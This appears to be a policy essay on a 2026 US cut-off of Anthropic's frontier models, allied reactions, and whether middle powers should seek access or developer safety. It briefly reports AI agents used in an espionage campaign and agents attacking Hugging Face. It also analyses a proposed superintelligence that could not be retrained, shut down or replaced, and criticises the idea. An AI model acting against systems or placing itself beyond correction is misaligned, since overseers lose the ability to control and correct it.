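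On 26 June Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's own, but Fable 5 stayed switched off. Anthropic described the partners as American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure.

The same day, OpenAI released its new GPT-5.6 models to only a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. The Stack's *OpenAI releases our strongest model yet* puts the number at 20, citing Bloomberg. OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it had limited the release at the government's request and did not want such a process to become the long-term default. Winter-Levy and his colleagues describe the government's action as a bar on public release. The difference between a request and a bar may have mattered little to OpenAI, which had just seen what happened to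 Anthropic.

Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day, 19 days after the first letter. According to Cyber Security News (2026), the company had agreed to look for and report security risks, to work with the government on how it releases current and future models, and to disclose malicious use. The Commerce Department kept the right to bring back the licences. Fable 5 returned worldwide, but MLex's summary mentions only American organisations as cleared to receive Mythos 5.

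By blocking the company's sales, Washington obtained in under three weeks much of what outsiders want from developers, including reports of security problems and a say in releases. But the reports go to Washington, not to the other countries that use the models.

### What other governments concluded

The G7 summit opened in Évian, France, three days after the directive. On the first evening, several members asked Lutnick for a "trusted partners" scheme that would let allied countries or companies use the best American models, according to The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a ‘trusted partners’ route to America’s top AI models*.

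Friedrich Merz, the German chancellor, said the technology's potential "should be available for all countries" (The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026)). Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, said democracies needed free access to advanced AI to protect their critical infrastructure, according to the Ukrainian outlet 24 Kanal, citing the Financial Times. President Emmanuel Macron of France warned that American companies could lose value if the United States could switch off access, and promised more money for French AI in case cooperation failed (WOKV). Sam Altman of OpenAI met many of the heads of state, who repeatedly told him they wanted AI companies to be dependable partners (Axios' *New global order* (2026)). He told the leaders, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine."

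A European Commission spokesman said the US restrictions on Anthropic showed Europe's need for technological sovereignty. The Commission had published its plans for technological sovereignty a week earlier. 24 Chasa's *Ограниченията на САЩ за Anthropic оголиха зависимостта на ЕС от AI*, a Bulgarian summary of a Politico story, quotes members of the European Parliament who wanted Europe to build leading models of its own. Canada's prime minister drew a similar lesson about depending on a few American firms, according to Semafor's *White House’s Anthropic block set to dominate G7*.

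After the United States held back two companies' most capable models because of worries about misuse, its allies mainly wanted access restored. They had some good reasons. The US directive singled out foreigners, including citizens of allied countries, and gave them no evidence of danger. Access can also reduce risk, because a hospital or power company can use a strong model to find weaknesses in its computers before an attacker does.

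But the cut-off also gave outsiders a reason to ask developers for less. Suppose a government values a testing rule at 12 points and the burden of enforcing it at 3, for a net benefit of 9. Losing the newest American models for a year would set it back 40 points. If it thinks the chance of that retaliation is 5%, the expected loss is 2 points and the rule is worth having, but if its estimate rises to 30%, the expected loss is 12 points, which is more than the net benefit.

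The directive was not retaliation, so it showed only that Washington could cut off foreigners and was willing to do it for security reasons. It also lasted only 19 days. At the same rate, the government would lose about 2 points from a repeat, which should not deter it even if a repeat were certain. A government that fears a long cut-off has more reason to hold back. Punishing a single country would also be easier than carrying out the June order, since a company can block users by location, as OpenAI did in Italy in 2023. The June order also covered foreigners inside the United States, so Anthropic had to switch off its models for everyone.

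Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that a state that produces AI can withdraw access to it within days, without notice, even from allies. They recommend that other countries negotiate guarantees of access and take further precautions, such as using models that anyone can download and pooling capability within a region.

### Leicht's case for resilience

Leicht, a Carnegie fellow, thinks outsiders should give up trying to influence how American and Chinese companies develop AI. One reason is that he expects Washington to help its companies evade foreign rules. His broader argument is that trying also harms the countries that do it. They have few people who understand advanced AI, and advocates who ask a government to use scarce leverage for a global good lose credibility with ministers worried about their own country. He would rather have those advocates help governments prepare for how AI will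 affect them.

He thinks criminals will target rich countries whose governments are slow to build defences. If AI companies take work and income from workers, the American government can tax those companies and redistribute the money, but most other governments can't. He also fears that countries will start wars if AI gives them a temporary military advantage, or if they think a rival is about to gain one.

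The evidence on cyber attacks supports part of this case. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a 2025 espionage campaign in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's coding agent against about 30 organisations. The agent did most of the work but broke into only a few of them. Campaigns of this kind have so far exploited familiar weaknesses, such as default passwords and unpatched software. Any government can help its hospitals and ministries fix these without US permission. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also found that attacks by current models tend to be fairly easy to detect.

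These defences may not be enough for long. Anthropic reported that an early version of Mythos found critical flaws in every major operating system and browser. Leicht's argument is also more persuasive about misuse than about catastrophe, because better passwords would do little against an AI system that people could no longer control, which is the danger that most worries those who want to restrain developers.

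His view of leverage may also be inconsistent, because if retaliation makes safety demands hopeless, it should threaten demands for access too. In an interview with Reed recorded a week after the cut-off, he recommended that middle powers join the American supply chain, offer computing power in return for access, and hold on to industries that the United States needs. He also expected Washington to respond to an allied attempt to build a frontier model with tariffs, less intelligence sharing and a refusal to supply chips.

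Demands for access and demands for safety differ mainly in what the United States would lose by agreeing. American companies want foreign customers, so they lose nothing when allies get access, and Washington loses only some control. Both would lose a lot from a long delay in training. This is a good argument against large safety demands, but it does not apply to small ones, such as a duty to report incidents. Leicht concedes that middle powers might again affect AI development if they first became strong enough.

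### How far ahead the best models are

Winter-Levy and his colleagues think the right strategy depends on how fast AI improves and on the "frontier premium", their term for how far the best models are ahead of cheap or open ones. Fast progress and a large premium would create a "Chokepoint World", in which one company or a small group keeps its lead and the United States restricts access much more tightly than it did in June. They advise some middle powers to find a position in the supply chain that makes Washington reluctant to cut them off. Their other scenarios are "Tiered Access", "Transform or Die" and "Adopt for Advantage", and they expect control of a chokepoint to be useful in almost any of them.

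They treat chokepoints as a way to keep access, but the size of the gap also affects what outsiders could gain from using one for safety:

| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider's loss if the United States cuts it off | Small, because it can download a model that is nearly as good | Large |
| Outsider's gain if the leading companies take more care | Small, because nearly equal models are already widely available | Large |

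Pressure for safety is worth most when the leading AI companies are far ahead, because they then create most of the danger. But that is also when an outside government has the most to lose by confronting Washington, so it will be most tempted to use its leverage for access instead. When the lead is small, an outsider can more safely annoy Washington, but it gains little by restraining the leading companies.

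In mid-2026 the leading American models had substantially stronger cyber capabilities than Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download. British and American government testers compared them, running the American models without the companies' outer safeguards. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the leading American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the best American models did so six or seven times. Woodward and Rogoyski say the gap is narrowing. A government that lost access to the American models would have been noticeably worse off, but would still have had a capable substitute for many tasks.

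### Access first, a slowdown later

An essay from Forethought proposes that middle powers pursue both aims in sequence. They would first secure access to American models and keep as much economic and military strength as they could. If the United States still seemed to be heading for total dominance, they would demand a pause or slowdown and insist that any superintelligence be designed to refuse to attack other countries or interfere with their sovereignty.

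The essay suggests that middle powers could secure access by hosting data centres, investing heavily in AI companies and using American models so widely that the companies could not do without their business. They could also build ties with China, so that they could credibly threaten to sell chips and chip-making equipment there instead of to the United States. The essay acknowledges that selling chips to China in this way is well outside what governments would now consider. Much later, middle powers might demand a means of destroying American data centres if Washington broke its promise of access.

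The first stage could make the second harder. Countries that have invested billions in AI companies, such as the Gulf states, would lose money if those companies slowed down. The chips and data centres that countries provide in exchange for access also help developers move faster. The essay also acknowledges that alerting middle powers to superintelligence could make it arrive sooner.

Leverage also shrinks while governments wait. Suppose the suppliers can do 20 points of harm to the United States today, and that harm shrinks by 30% a year as the country builds its own factories, to 14 points after one year and 9.8 after two. The suppliers could secure a slowdown that Washington counts as a 12-point loss during the first year, but no longer by the end of the second. The essay accepts that leverage falls over time, so it advises governments to push all along, for example by asking how the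 models that the US government uses are designed to behave.

The demand that superintelligence refuse to crush other countries is even harder to meet. The promise would be binding only if the United States could not retrain the system, switch it off or replace it. The essay concedes that this would mean permanently handing power to AI, which many Americans might consider insane, and that other countries would struggle to verify the arrangement. The arrangement would protect middle powers from American domination, but it would increase the risk of losing control, because nobody could correct the system if its goals turned out to be wrong.

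Conjecture and ControlAI put prevention first, and members of their proposed treaty would give up American AI services to press for a ban on superintelligence. The June cut-off could make governments less willing to do this, because it made them more aware of how much they would miss the models. It could also make them more willing, because it made access less valuable, since a government can't rely on models that another country may switch off.

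### What governments have asked for

One test of these positions is what governments without frontier developers asked for in 2026. The count below covers their public demands and stated aims, sorted by whether they concern access, safety or both. Plans to build AI domestically count as access.

| Occasion | Access or own AI | Developers' safety | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada–Norway statement on a February meeting | 4 | 0 | 1 |
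| Six reactions to the cut-off, June | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| EU requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, from August | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Leaders' call, September | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Britain's request to go on testing models, October | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Australia's planned law, November | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 8 | 5 | 5 |

The Norwegian government's *Canada-Norway Joint Statement on Sovereign Technology and AI Cooperation* lists five areas where the two countries might work together, starting with access to computing power. Only one area mentions safety, as a design principle for frontier models they might develop together. The statement contains no requests to American or Chinese companies.

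Four of the June reactions, from Merz, Modi, Canada's prime minister and the Commission's spokesman, were about access or dependence. The other two were mixed. Macron also spoke of a need for regulation, and Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, combined a plea for partnership with the remark that "we test planes before flying them".

All eight demands for access alone came before July, and all five for safety alone came later, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Several governments raised both concerns. Norway and Canada discussed computing power in February, then joined the September call for mandatory testing. Germany asked for access in June and signed the same call. These governments seem to want both access and safety, and to ask for whichever the latest scare has made urgent. The timing has other causes too, since the EU could enforce its rules only from August.

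The table is a small selection and leaves out commercial deals. Abu Dhabi's oil company agreed to use OpenAI's models in November, so the pursuit of access continued after July. Governments may also have made safety demands in private.

National strategies also aim more at access than at cutting risk. Winter-Levy and his colleagues group middle powers' investments under supply-chain leverage, sovereign models, wider adoption and talent. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) recommends that countries specialise in part of the supply chain, align with a superpower, share sovereignty with other countries, or use AI from several sources. These are mainly ways for a country to gain control over the AI it uses, though countries that shared sovereignty might also influence developers.

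Governments have used their leverage more for access and trade than for safety. The United Arab Emirates cut its AI ties with China and promised investment in order to get chips. The EU promised to buy American chips to avoid higher tariffs, and Canada gave up its digital services tax to restart trade talks. The Netherlands has used its influence in Washington to defend ASML's right to sell chipmaking machines to China. None of these governments is known to have asked for safer AI in the same talks. The EU has backed its safety demands with possible fines, and Australia has promised penalties, but no government is known to have threatened to withhold chips, chipmaking machines or money over safety.

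### Demands that serve both aims

A government can sometimes reduce risk and keep access at the same time. Britain's AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its release, according to Anthropic. Early testing lets the company fix faults and gives the government time to protect its own systems against the model's capabilities. It is a small burden on the developer, so a government may be able to arrange it without making threats. But testers usually can't stop a release, and the US government interrupted Britain's access later in the year.

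Incident reporting may be the easiest demand of this kind for a developer to meet. Anthropic has already agreed to report security risks and malicious use of the two models to the US government. Sending a report to an affected country as well would take almost no extra work, and that country could secure its systems sooner. The United States might object that foreign governments would learn from such reports how to attack American models. A short notice that named the affected system but left out the method of attack would answer most of that objection, and would have been enough for Australia to take the Medicare portal offline.

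In a more ambitious deal, an outsider would promise something the developer state values, such as chips or data-centre space, in return for guaranteed, continued access to models that had passed an independent audit. A company can't give this guarantee alone, because Washington can override its arrangements with customers, as the June directive did to Anthropic's. Washington would have to give the guarantee too, perhaps as part of the trusted-partners scheme. US officials at the G7 summit discussed leading an effort to coordinate global AI standards, according to Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (2026), so allies could have asked for audits and access in the same talks.

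The outsider would also have to be willing to refuse a model that failed its audit, even if the outsider's own companies badly wanted it. The guarantee could make refusing easier by covering older models. Suppose a government values keeping an unaudited model out of its hospitals and banks at 5 points. If the developer responded to a refusal by withdrawing everything, the government would lose 10 points, so it would probably accept the new model. If the guarantee kept the previous, audited model running, the government might lose only 2 points, and refusing would be worthwhile. In June, Anthropic's older models stayed available throughout the cut-off, so this arrangement is at least technically easy.

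Some demands for access make safety harder to achieve. A European frontier model would protect Europe against another cut-off, but it would also add a competitor to the race. Leicht estimates that an allied project would need about 3 million advanced chips, which only Washington could approve. Wider access to the strongest cyber models would help defenders in allied countries, but it would also give criminals more chances to steal or misuse the models. A government that wants both access and safety would do better to ask for early access for its defenders than for a release to everyone at once.
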